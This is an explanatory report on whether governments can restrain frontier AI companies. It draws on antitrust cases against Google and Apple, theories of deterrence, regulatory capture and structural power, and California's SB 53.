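# Whether Governments Can Restrain Private AI Developers: Evidence from Google, Apple, Nuclear Energy and Rockets

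## What it means to restrain a technology company

Frontier developers are the few companies, most of them American or Chinese, that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Governments, armies and ordinary businesses increasingly depend on their systems, and some of the people who build them warn that later systems could do great damage. A central dispute in AI governance is whether a state can make these companies do what they would rather not do, and whether it still could if their systems became much more powerful. People who disagree about this often have different precedents in mind. Some think of Google and Apple, which remain among the richest companies in the world after years in court, while others think of nuclear energy and rockets, which states brought under tight control.

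### Two expectations

The pessimistic expectation rests on a long run of lawsuits. *Big Tech remedies*, a review by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, traces competition law's focus on big technology firms to American and European decisions against Microsoft in 2004. Governments have since sued or fined Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta, and all four are still very large. Legal scholar Simon Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) describes government lawyers in such fights as "hopelessly outgunned". If officials struggle with search engines and app stores, they can expect to do worse against AI companies, whose products change every few months. AI companies are also unlikely to run short of money, so they can treat a fine as another business expense. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* quotes OpenAI researchers who thought it plausible that private spending on advanced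 AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country.

The opposite expectation starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of state power as "the monopoly over the legitimate use of force", which Singh and Reuel (2025) cite in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*. The police can enter a company's data centre and switch it off. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* treats that monopoly as something a nation-state must keep, which puts the state in conflict with any corporation that holds a weapon.

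Ben Thompson made this argument most bluntly in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, in March 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Thompson wrote that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. Anthropic's chief executive compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparable, Thompson concluded, the company must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove its chief executive. People who hold this view can also cite June 2026, when a single US government order led Anthropic to switch off two new models for all users worldwide.

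The two arguments are about somewhat different things. The lawsuits were mostly about prices, market share and access to customers, and no Western government used close to its full power in them. Thompson's argument is about why a government would want to subdue a company whose models rivalled its army, and Thompson grants that no current model does. A government that wants control may still not get it in time. Seth Herd argues in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* that governments will want control of very capable AI and have plenty of power to take it within their own borders. Stopping the spread of software and techniques is much harder.

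The pessimist's own sources contain evidence on both sides. Chesterman, who thinks government lawyers are outmatched, also recounts how Britain dissolved the East India Company in 1858 and took over its territories and armies. In the same account, China broke up technology companies between 2020 and 2023, at a cost of trillions of dollars in share value. States have defeated large companies before, but it is uncertain which states would do it, over what issues, and how fast.

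### The companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of safety practices, covers nine leading developers. Five belong to American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and Mistral is French. The index does not cover Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power.

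These are very large businesses. The Associated Press article *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026) put Alphabet, Google's parent, at $4.54 trillion in early June. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX was worth $1.25 trillion after it absorbed xAI in February. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) reported that by late November Anthropic traded publicly at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI, still private, was worth slightly more.

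Several of these firms were in trouble with competition authorities long before they became frontier developers. Google is the clearest case. It built its Gemini models in response to OpenAI's ChatGPT and put them into Maps and search. A US court has found that Google broke the law in its search business, so an order about search can apply directly to its AI products. Meta and Microsoft have also faced competition cases, and Alibaba was a target of the Chinese campaign. Apple has a long antitrust record but is not among the nine, so its behaviour is evidence about how a rich technology company treats regulators and only indirectly about AI. The older cases provide no direct evidence about OpenAI, founded in 2015, or Anthropic, founded in 2021.

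Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier developers need a more precise definition than "at or near the highest level". The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) uses computing power. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later adjustments as well as the original training run. The law places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A fixed number is easy to check but becomes outdated, so a state department must review the definitions every year, according to the National Law Review. The legislators also conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day be dangerous enough to need separate legislation.

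### Restraint and five tests for it

Restraint here means that a government gets a company to do something, or stop doing something, against the company's wishes. This is close to Weber's idea of power, the chance of carrying out one's will despite resistance.

Restraint is not necessarily good. A government restrains a developer whether its regulator makes the developer add a safeguard or its defence ministry makes the developer remove it. Thompson's argument, if correct, shows that the state would win such a contest, but not whether anyone would be safer afterwards.

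Obedience alone is weak evidence of restraint, because the company may have meant to act that way already. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a document on how they manage catastrophic risk. The legislators observed that the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, though not all of them did so consistently or in enough detail. The requirement restrains a company only to the extent that it would otherwise have published less, or stopped publishing when it became inconvenient.

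Five questions help to judge any particular attempt:

1. Did the company comply? A fine it pays while carrying on as before is not compliance.
2. Did the harm or the market outcome change? Imagine a phone maker that obeys an order to offer users a choice of browser, after which nearly everyone picks the browser they already had.
3. How long did it take? Ten years may be tolerable in a dispute over fees. Several generations of AI models would pass in that time.
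4. Did the change last, or did the company return to its old conduct once the order expired or officials looked elsewhere?
5. Was the action lawful and reviewable, meaning that the government had a legal basis for it and an independent court could examine and overturn it?

The first four are close to the standards that competition authorities set for themselves. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares its members' policies, says a remedy should stop the harmful conduct and its effects, prevent a repeat, come as soon as possible, and be something officials can verify and enforce. On the second question, though, the authorities ask for less. The OECD says they cannot guarantee any particular market result, and that a remedy works if it creates realistic new opportunities for competition. So when the dominant company's market share barely moves, an agency can still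 count the case as a success, though a critic who looks only at market share will call it a failure.

A restraint that does well on the fifth question often does poorly on the third. Court cases are slow partly because the company gets to see the evidence and answer it. The June 2026 order took effect overnight, and Fried notes in *Who Governs the Machine?* that it came with no public explanation of its technical grounds. A government that could act only in that way would be fast, but nobody outside it could check whether it had a good reason to act.

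### Authority, capacity and will

A government that wants to restrain a company needs the legal power to act (authority), the staff and knowledge to act well (capacity), and the political readiness to act (will). An invented country shows what happens when one is missing:

- No authority: the inspectors know that a model is dangerous and the minister wants it withdrawn, but no statute allows anyone to order that.
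- No capacity: the statute exists and the minister is eager, but the agency has two engineers, who cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one.
- No will: the agency has the power and the experts, and the minister tells it to wait until the company has announced its new data centre.

Much of the disagreement between the two expectations is about whether governments lack political will or capacity. "Outgunned" lawyers are a capacity problem. Thompson claims that will appears once the stakes are high enough. The Chinese case fits this claim, since Chesterman explains it by Beijing's readiness to accept consequences that Washington or Brussels might not. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind whose book Chesterman reviews, finds both will and capacity lacking today. Even if a crisis produced the will, governments would still need engineers, who take years to recruit and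 train.

A government's will to restrain these companies is also unsteady because it has reasons to help them. Singh and Reuel list ways states strengthen AI firms, including subsidies, favoured access to chips and energy, and protection from antitrust cases. The firms in turn provide military tools and economic growth. A government deciding whether to restrain a developer may also be its customer and want it to beat a foreign rival.

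"The government" is several bodies. Legislatures write the law, the executive and its agencies apply it, courts can block both, and states such as California pass rules of their own. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers found to endanger national security that bars them from some or all government work. According to Fried, a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the designation in March, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend it. One government's order can also affect other countries. European officials had no part in the June order, but their citizens also lost access to the two models, and a French government advisory council called the episode "the materialization of the kill switch".

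### The legal vocabulary

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, prohibits monopolization and agreements that restrict competition. The American statutes are short and general. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guide to them that Congress left courts to decide which practices are illegal based on the facts of each case. A law from the horse-and-buggy era can therefore apply to a search engine, but the government may have to prove anew in each case that a practice is illegal.

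An antitrust case has two stages. In the United States, a court first decides whether the company broke the law (the liability ruling) and then what to do about it (the remedy). The European Commission, the EU's executive, can take both steps itself. Under the rules set out in the EU's *Remedies and Commitments in Abuse Cases*, once it finds an infringement, it may impose remedies that are proportionate and necessary to end it. A company can lose the liability ruling and still keep its business nearly intact after the remedy, though news reports tend to treat the liability ruling as the defeat.

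Remedies come in two main forms. A structural remedy changes what a company owns, for example through a forced sale or a breakup, while a behavioural remedy changes how the company acts. A US court ordered Microsoft's breakup in 2000, but after an appeal the case ended in behavioural remedies. A government's capacity matters most for behavioural remedies, because someone has to monitor the company for years, whereas a sale is generally done once. An authority may choose a mild remedy because of proportionality rather than timidity. Under that principle, as the OECD describes it, an authority with several equally effective options must choose the one that burdens the company least.

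Most antitrust cases are after-the-fact enforcement, which officials begin once they suspect harm. Advance rules apply before anyone has proved harm. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, places ongoing duties on "gatekeepers", the large platform companies that the Commission designates. SB 53 is also an advance rule. It requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it releases the model, and to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

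A licence goes further, because the company has to wait for permission and the authority can refuse. Britain adopted licensing for research on human embryos and banned experiments beyond fourteen days after fertilization. SB 53 requires no licence, so a developer that has published its report can release the model without asking anyone. Export controls, the kind of law behind the June 2026 order, do require licences. Companies need them before they can send listed goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or share them with foreign nationals.

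### Competition and safety are different aims

Antitrust law exists, in the FTC's words, "to protect the process of competition for the benefit of consumers". SB 53 instead addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control.

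A government can achieve one of these aims without achieving the other, and the two can conflict. A court that opened a market to five new AI developers would have succeeded by antitrust standards, but if the newcomers then cut their testing short to catch up, the public would be in more danger than before. The Future of Life Institute cites this kind of pressure, which may reward profit over safety, as a reason for grading the companies. A judge cannot simply add safety requirements to an antitrust order, because a remedy must correct the harm to competition established in the case and, according to the OECD, may serve no other purpose.

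Failures in antitrust are also an imperfect guide to how well governments could regulate AI. Competition officials who take eight years to free a market can still do some good at the end, although customers have overpaid in the meantime, whereas safety officials who act only after a catastrophe have failed. The slowness of antitrust is therefore an alarming precedent if AI law has to rely on trials after the harm, but a weaker one if it works through advance rules or licences. The older cases are more useful on narrower questions common to competition and safety law, such as whether officials can get the facts from a company that knows its own product far better than they do, and whether the company obeys an order once its appeals have run out.

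## Theories of why states prevail over companies or fail to

Whether a company obeys a government depends partly on what it would lose by disobeying, whether officials want a confrontation, whether the country can do without the company's products, and whether officials understand those products. Economists and political scientists had theories about these factors long before frontier AI models existed. The theories imply different remedies, since a larger fine, for example, would not stop officials from sympathising with the industry they oversee.

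### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the theory of deterrence its standard form. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break the law when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Lawbreakers, in this view, have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as:

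EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is the value the offender places on money. For a company that is indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y − pf. If G is the extra profit from breaking the law, the penalty deters only when pf is greater than G.

Delay makes the penalty smaller, because a company that pays years later can invest the money in the meantime. With an interest rate r and a delay of t years, the condition for deterrence becomes:

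pf / (1 + r)^t > G

A hypothetical company could gain $4 billion by breaking the law, with a 50% chance of a $3 billion fine seven years later. The expected fine is $1.5 billion, or about $0.77 billion today when discounted at 10% a year, so the company would expect to come out more than $3.2 billion ahead. With the same odds and delay, only a fine above about $15.6 billion would deter it. Even an immediate and certain fine of $3 billion would be too small. Anyone judging the European fines on Google and Apple should therefore compare them with the profits from the conduct they punished, not with what an ordinary business could afford.

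Doubling the chance of conviction and doubling the fine have the same effect on a risk-neutral company, but they cost the government different amounts. Investigators and judges are expensive, while a fine mostly moves money from the company to the treasury. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to convict very few of them and punish those few very severely. He notes, however, that judges and juries may then be unwilling to convict.

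An order to stop works differently from a fine because it removes the gain itself. Suppose the $4 billion is the present value of equal yearly profits over seven years, about $0.82 billion a year. An order at the end of the first year takes away $3.25 billion of that value, but one at the end of the sixth year takes away only $0.42 billion. It does this without a fine, so how early the order comes matters more than the size of any penalty attached to it. The company could defy the order, but officials would already know where to look, and a penalty for defiance would be more likely than the original fine and would come sooner.

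The theory predicts that fines will do little to change an AI developer's behaviour if it expects a leading position worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and that a prompt order or a licence will do much more. The exception is a gain or harm that an order cannot reverse. For example, if a developer has released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, an order to withdraw it does not remove the copies people already have.

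Becker's formula, in which deterrence depends on the likelihood and severity of punishment, fits companies imperfectly. An executive who decides to break the law may leave before the company is fined, and the shareholders pay the fine. A company may also not know that its conduct violates antitrust law until a court rules. Becker cites two early studies which found that likelier and heavier punishments both reduced offending, and that likelihood usually mattered more. But these studies are weak evidence about companies, because they covered seven types of serious crime such as burglary and car theft.

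Catastrophic risk is even harder to handle with fines, because a company can't pay more than it owns and a large enough disaster would do more damage than that. Becker also sought the level of enforcement that minimizes the total loss to society, which means leaving some offences unpunished. That may be reasonable for overcharging, but few people would accept it for an accident that kills thousands.

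### Regulators who serve the industry

In Becker's model, the government wants to enforce its laws, within reason. The economist George Stigler thought governments often had other aims. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. The article became the standard statement of the idea of "regulatory capture", although, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out, the phrase never appears in it.

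Capture in this sense starts because producers are better organised than consumers. A rule that raises prices may cost each consumer a little and earn each producer a lot. ProMarket (2021) credits the economist Mancur Olson with the idea that a small group of producers can act together more easily, for example by lobbying and financing campaigns. Stigler argued that industries often seek rules instead of cash because new companies would enter to share a subsidy, whereas a rule can keep them out. The American Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had not allowed a single new trunk airline by the time Stigler wrote.

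This theory predicts that leading AI developers will support licences and expensive tests that newcomers cannot afford. Such rules may still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version of the theory, in which a rule can improve safety and also favour large companies. American drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, and established firms bear that cost more easily than small innovators. The banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

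Stigler's theory is difficult to test because it can explain favours to both large and small companies. He expected small companies to have more influence in politics than in the market. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. California's SB 53 is therefore not a clear counterexample, even though its heaviest duties fall on the largest developers.

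Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that scholars often infer capture from who benefits from a rule. Almost every rule benefits someone, so finding a beneficiary doesn't show that the beneficiary arranged the rule. They discuss an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law regulating railroads. Olney predicted that the federal railroad commission would come to share the industry's outlook as it aged. Later writers treated the letter as evidence of capture, though it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

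Carpenter and Moss ask much more of anyone who alleges capture. They want the accuser to give an account of the public interest that others can challenge, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the move. A well-known American case fails this test. In 1927 the federal radio regulator refused to open more frequencies, and many scholars attributed the decision to established broadcasters who feared competition. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a closer study found essentially no evidence for this explanation. Listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

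Moss and Carpenter also think that capture is a matter of degree. Imagine a testing requirement for AI models with benefits of 10 and costs of 4. If developers' influence reduces the benefits by 3, the public still gains 3 and should keep the rule while trying to improve it. If it reduces them by 7, the public loses 1 and would be better off with no rule or a new one. They call the first case weak capture and the second strong capture, and suspect that strong capture is rare. To limit capture, courts can review a regulator's decisions, the public can comment on draft rules, and agencies can consult independent experts or assign some of their staff to argue against the prevailing view.

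In their account, industries now try to weaken or remove rules more often than they try to turn them against competitors. Officials may also sincerely adopt an industry's outlook without any bargain, which James Kwak, another contributor to the book, calls cultural capture. An AI agency that recruited most of its engineers from AI developers would be vulnerable to this. AI companies' spending on lobbying does not prove capture, because it does not show whether the lobbying changed the rules.

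New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* finds the test for regulatory capture very demanding because the public interest is so hard to identify. Carpenter and Moss concede that even the case that comes closest to meeting it, against the Civil Aeronautics Board, is incomplete. They accept that they may miss some real capture, but argue that false accusations are currently the more common error. Their strict standard is sensible for historians, but a legislature designing an AI agency has less reason to wait for proof, because independent experts and court review are useful even if nobody tries to capture the agency.

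### Companies that others depend on

A company can influence a government without lobbying it. In 1977 the political scientist Charles Lindblom wrote of the "privileged position of business". Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies the phrase to Tesla's dealings with the government of Brandenburg, the German state where it opened a large factory. Lindblom explained the mechanism in a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison". *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises his argument that many reforms automatically bring punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. Companies invest less or go elsewhere, without any executive having to make a threat, and politicians who foresee this may never propose the reform.

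Companies have structural power when governments hesitate to restrain them because they depend on them. If this operates in AI, governments will hesitate to restrain a developer whose data centres bring investment or whose models run public services. The theory is difficult to prove because the hesitation may leave no public trace, such as a defeated bill. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2019) cites the political scientist David Vogel's objection that business does not always get what it wants. Scholars have since come to treat structural power as varying between countries, periods and companies.

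Culpepper and Thelen add a different source of influence, which they call platform power. People rely on services such as Google and Amazon every day and value the convenience enough to oppose rules that threaten it. Politicians who confront such a company worry less about lost jobs than about angry users. Companies can also mobilise those users directly. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers’ rights in California* describes how Google used its services to lobby Australians against laws that would make it pay for news.

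A 2018 poll supports the idea that Americans trusted these companies more than regulators, at least on one question. In the poll, cited by Culpepper and Thelen, 56% wanted technology companies to restrict false information online even if that limited freedom of information, while only 39% wanted the government to do it.

The alliance between users and platforms can break. People tend to think as consumers while a service is cheap and convenient, and as citizens when they see a threat to privacy or elections. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data from the large platforms. Public outrage helped strengthen a European privacy law that had until then attracted heavy corporate lobbying but little public interest. After the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, a new online privacy law in California went from draft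 to statute in a week. Culpepper and Thelen also expect platform power to have less effect on courts and independent regulators, which are less exposed to public opinion than legislatures.

A popular chatbot could protect its developer in the same way, but a serious accident could quickly end that protection. The theory probably fits AI less well than it fits a dominant search engine, because users who can switch to a competing chatbot in minutes have less reason to defend the one they use. A developer that sells mainly to businesses and governments lacks this kind of public support, though its customers may depend on it even more.

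Companies also depend on states. According to the New York Review of Books, Lindblom held that markets exist only under the protection of political authority and that every form of authority uses markets. Singh and Reuel apply a similar idea to AI. They sort events into four types, according to whether the state or the company acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other side. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek strengthens the state when it censors its models' answers as the law requires. Hundreds of Chinese products and government services reportedly use DeepSeek's technology, and Singh and Reuel warn that such arrangements can make a government dependent on a company in the long run.

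The side that can replace the other sooner has the stronger position. A ministry that can switch to another developer's model within a month has little to fear if its current developer refuses to cooperate. The US government, by contrast, relies on SpaceX for launches and has few alternatives. Singh and Reuel offer no measure of how quickly each side could replace the other. They illustrate their framework with four case studies, so it is more useful for describing a relationship than for predicting who will win a dispute.

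### What officials know and when they know it

Officials who are willing to restrain a company and independent of it may still not know enough to act well. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. Singh and Reuel count this secrecy as an obstacle to outside oversight. If officials have to ask the company how its product works, the company can influence what they learn.

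Moss and Carpenter report the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that regulators in complex industries may make decisions that seem to favour business, and so resemble capture, because they need its specialised knowledge. The public may still be better off than it would be under a ban or with no regulation. Moss and Carpenter cite American drug regulation as a case where the problem is avoidable, because the information that regulation produces outweighs the difficulty. A company must supply evidence before it can sell a drug, so secrecy delays its own revenue.

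Governments may also learn of a technology's harms too late. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but cannot foresee most of its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and businesses rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The large platforms followed this pattern. Culpepper and Thelen find that the platforms created markets and grew to scale before policymakers had written rules for them. Baer and Wheeler similarly argue in *Too little, too late* that slow, after-the-fact antitrust enforcement cannot keep up with technology markets.

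If the Collingridge dilemma holds for AI, officials will have to choose between acting on guesses and acting after businesses have reorganized around the models. Critics think this choice is too stark. Developers and officials can learn a good deal from tests and limited releases before a model is in wide use. Lawmakers can also write rules that are easy to revise, as California did when it required a yearly review of SB 53's definitions. Collingridge himself recommended decisions that people could easily correct if they turned out badly. Entrenchment makes control harder, but a government may still decide to impose it.

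Slow procedures can help a company in a lawsuit but hurt it in licensing. A company being sued usually continues to earn money from the disputed conduct during the case, but one that needs a licence earns nothing from the product until officials decide. Slow licensing therefore also holds up useful products. Stigler counted such delays among the costs of regulation to an industry. He cites a study which found that gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state, because of federal reviews.

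### The case for the state

Stigler's theory of capture begins with the state's "power to coerce", which even the largest company lacks. The state can take money through taxes and direct the decisions of households and firms without their consent. Industries try to capture regulators because this power is so valuable, but a government can also use it against them.

AI developers are exposed to state pressure because they need large amounts of equipment in known places. Singh and Reuel list electricity, chips and cloud computing among the resources a state could withhold. They cite a forecast that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than twice the earlier level. A developer can move its registered headquarters to another country fairly easily, but it would need years to rebuild its data centres and power supply there.

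A government can also change the law. If the maximum fine is $3 billion, legislators can raise it or require a licence instead. If a court decides that an agency lacks authority, legislators can usually grant it. A company can campaign against these changes but has no legislative power of its own. People who emphasise these advantages predict that states will win any dispute they consider vital with an AI developer, and attribute states' past defeats mostly to a lack of will.

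The prediction that states prevail when they really try is hard to disprove, because its defenders can count any victory as proof of the state's strength and explain any defeat as a lack of effort. A fair test needs signs of will that are visible before the result, such as a larger budget, new staff, or a public commitment to accept economic losses.

States can also stop work by force more easily than they can direct it. Police can close a data centre, but they cannot easily make unwilling engineers improve the model inside it, and closing it does not affect copies already abroad.

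Several of these mechanisms can operate in one dispute. The most informative cases are those in which the theories lead to different expectations.

| Theory | Observation that would favour it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Companies pay fines and carry on, but stop when a prompt order removes the profit | Companies change their conduct after fines far smaller than the gain |
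| Capture | Records show that developers deliberately moved a regulator away from the public interest | Officials enforce costly rules that the leading developers opposed |
| Structural power | Governments abandon rules for fear of losing investment or services, with little lobbying | Governments act despite a large and obvious economic cost |
| Platform power | Popular companies escape new rules until a scandal turns users against them | Legislators restrict a popular service without a scandal and lose no support |
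| Mutual dependence | Governments are firmer with developers they can replace | Governments are just as firm with developers they cannot replace |
| Information and pace | Officials misjudge a product, or act after it has changed | Officials with early access set requirements that work |
| State coercion | A government that has already committed money and staff gets prompt compliance | A committed government with clear legal authority fails on its own territory |

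## United States court cases against Google and Apple

Federal judges have ruled twice since 2024 that Google holds illegal monopolies, and in 2025 another judge held Apple in contempt for evading an order about its App Store. None of these judges made either company sell a business, but the order in the search case covers some of Google's AI products.

### Google search

In October 2020 the Justice Department and eleven states sued Google for monopolizing internet search. Another 38 jurisdictions, led by Colorado, brought a similar suit, and the court combined the two. The case was mostly about Google's payments to phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make it the default search engine, which a device uses unless the owner picks another. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026),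 these contracts cost Google more than $26 billion a year. Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022.

Judge Amit Mehta held a ten-week trial in Washington in 2023 and ruled against Google in August 2024. He reasoned that a search engine improves by recording what people search for and which results they choose. Better results attract more users, more users bring in more advertising money, and that money pays for the next round of default contracts. Mehta found that the contracts put half of the American search market out of rivals' reach, which kept rivals from collecting enough data to catch up. Google's share of US searches rose from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020, when Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6%. A start-up called Neeva built its own index of the web and could answer 60% of queries without help, but it closed within four years of launching its search engine. Google could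 raise the price of its text advertisements, often by 5 to 15% at a time.

The government asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for search defaults entirely. In September 2025, after a three-week hearing, he refused both requests. On Chrome, he applied a principle from the earlier Microsoft case, that a more drastic remedy needs stronger proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. He found that the contracts had contributed significantly to Google's dominance but were not its only cause. The government has not appealed this part of the ruling.

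Mehta allowed the payments for a different reason. He feared that a ban would harm the companies that depend partly on Google's money, and the markets in which they sell phones and browsers. He accepted that a ban could stimulate competition, and that without one distributors would tend to stay with Google because it can pay the most. He could not predict with any certainty that the harm would occur, but he thought the risk "reason enough not to proceed". This resembles structural power, although the dependent parties were other businesses, including Apple, and the person who held back was a judge who did not face election.

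The order he did make, which lasts six years, has four main parts:

- Google may still pay to be the default, but it may not demand exclusivity. Distributors must be free to change the default every year and to set a different one for, say, private browsing. Similar limits apply to Google's AI apps.
- Google must give qualified competitors a single copy of certain data from its search index, along with some of the data it collects from users' searches.
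- For five years, Google must also supply these competitors with search results and text advertisements. A competitor can use Google's results for up to 40% of its queries in the first year and for fewer each year after that.
- A technical committee advises the government on enforcement, including which competitors should qualify and how they must protect the data.

Mehta entered final judgment on December 5, 2025, just over five years after the suit began. Google appealed, and the government and the states appealed over Google's payments to be the default search engine. The states argue that without a ban on these payments, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to a filing described in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had not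 scheduled a hearing when the government filed its final brief on October 21, 2026. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides wanted a hearing as early as December 9.

### Google's advertising technology

The second government case, over online advertising, began in Virginia in January 2023. When someone opens a news site, an automated auction usually decides which ads appear. Google runs the software that publishers use to offer ad space (DFP), the exchange that holds the auction (AdX) and the most popular tools for bidding in it. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized parts of this business and unlawfully tied AdX to DFP.

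The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell both, but Judge Brinkema refused in September 2026. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes and criticizes her reasons. She thought that a sale would be very complex, that rules on conduct could achieve the same result, and that courts do not order sales in tying cases. She also faulted the government for not having found a buyer. Several companies had testified that they were interested but could not commit before examining the business, which Montoya considers normal for any acquisition.

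Google must now let competing exchanges work with DFP on the same terms as AdX and share live auction data with them. It also may not steer bids from its main advertising tool to its own exchange unless this serves the advertiser's goals. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will supervise Google for six years. The government had asked for fifteen years. It had also asked for protections against retaliation, most of which Brinkema rejected. Montoya notes that much of what she ordered was uncontroversial, since Google had proposed some of it.

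Even so, publishers and Google's smaller competitors expect some benefit from the changes. The chief executive of PubMatic, an advertising technology firm, thinks the order opens both sides of the market for the first time in about 15 years. The liability ruling also helps private plaintiffs. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* describes how publishers in a New York suit rely on the government's victory while Google tries to postpone their trial.

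### Competition from AI as a reason for caution

Both judges cited the rise of AI as a reason for milder remedies. A forced sale is hard to reverse, and it may cause disruption for little benefit if a new technology is about to restore competition anyway.

Mehta thought AI companies were in a better financial position to challenge Google than older search engines had been. A well-funded chatbot developer might outbid Google for a place on a phone, which a small search company never could. This made Google's continued payments "more palatable" to him than they had been when the liability phase ended. Brinkema was concerned that AI could "threaten the stability and growth" of display advertising on the open web. People who get answers from a chatbot may visit fewer websites, for example, which leaves less advertising space to sell. She acknowledged that AI had made less headway in advertising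 technology than in search.

The Justice Department argues instead that if AI products threaten Google's dominance, the courts should act while the threat exists, because Google can spend its monopoly profits on suppressing it. Montoya adds that events since the ruling have gone against Mehta's forecast, as Google has used AI to extend its position in search. Mehta hedged somewhat by including AI companies among the competitors that can receive Google's data and by offering to reconsider a payment ban if competition did not recover. But Google would keep paying for defaults during a second round of hearings.

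The judges had a real reason for caution, because a breakup designed around old facts may miss the current problem. The appeals court in the Microsoft case observed in 2001 that six years is a very long time in the computer industry. Applied generally, however, this argument would excuse almost any technology company, since some new product is nearly always about to disrupt its market. It would apply especially to frontier developers, whose products change faster than search engines do. A safety regulator has less reason to accept it, because a new competitor does not make an existing model less dangerous.

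### Apple

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, brought the most revealing case against Apple. It sued in August 2020 over Apple's 30% commission on digital purchases inside iPhone apps. Apple also prohibited apps from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay. In September 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's antitrust claims but ruled that this prohibition violated California's unfair competition law. She ordered Apple to let developers include buttons and links to other ways of paying.

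Apple had the order suspended during its appeals, so the order took effect only in January 2024, after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (Smith, 2025), an opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, describes what Apple did next. Apple had considered two ways to comply. It could charge nothing on purchases made through a link but tightly restrict how links looked and where they appeared, or charge 27% and relax most of the restrictions. It chose to combine the 27% commission with the tight restrictions.

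On a $10 purchase inside an app, Apple kept $3 and the developer received $7. If the customer followed a link and bought on the web instead, Apple took $2.70 and the developer paid a card processor more than 30 cents, which left the developer with less than $7. Apple's staff had expected this discount to be too small to attract many developers. They also studied how many customers would give up on the way to an outside website, and calculated the point at which developers would lose money by using links. Every customer who tapped a link saw a warning that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases on the web. At a hearing in May 2024, Apple had no evidence that any large developer was willing to accept its terms.

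Gonzalez Rogers suspected that Apple was withholding information and had invented its justification for the court, so she demanded the internal documents behind the decision. Apple claimed legal privilege over many of them, then withdrew or lost most of these claims. The dispute kept the hearing from resuming until February 2025. On April 30, 2025, she held Apple in contempt and prohibited it from charging any commission on purchases outside apps. Apple changed its American App Store rules within days.

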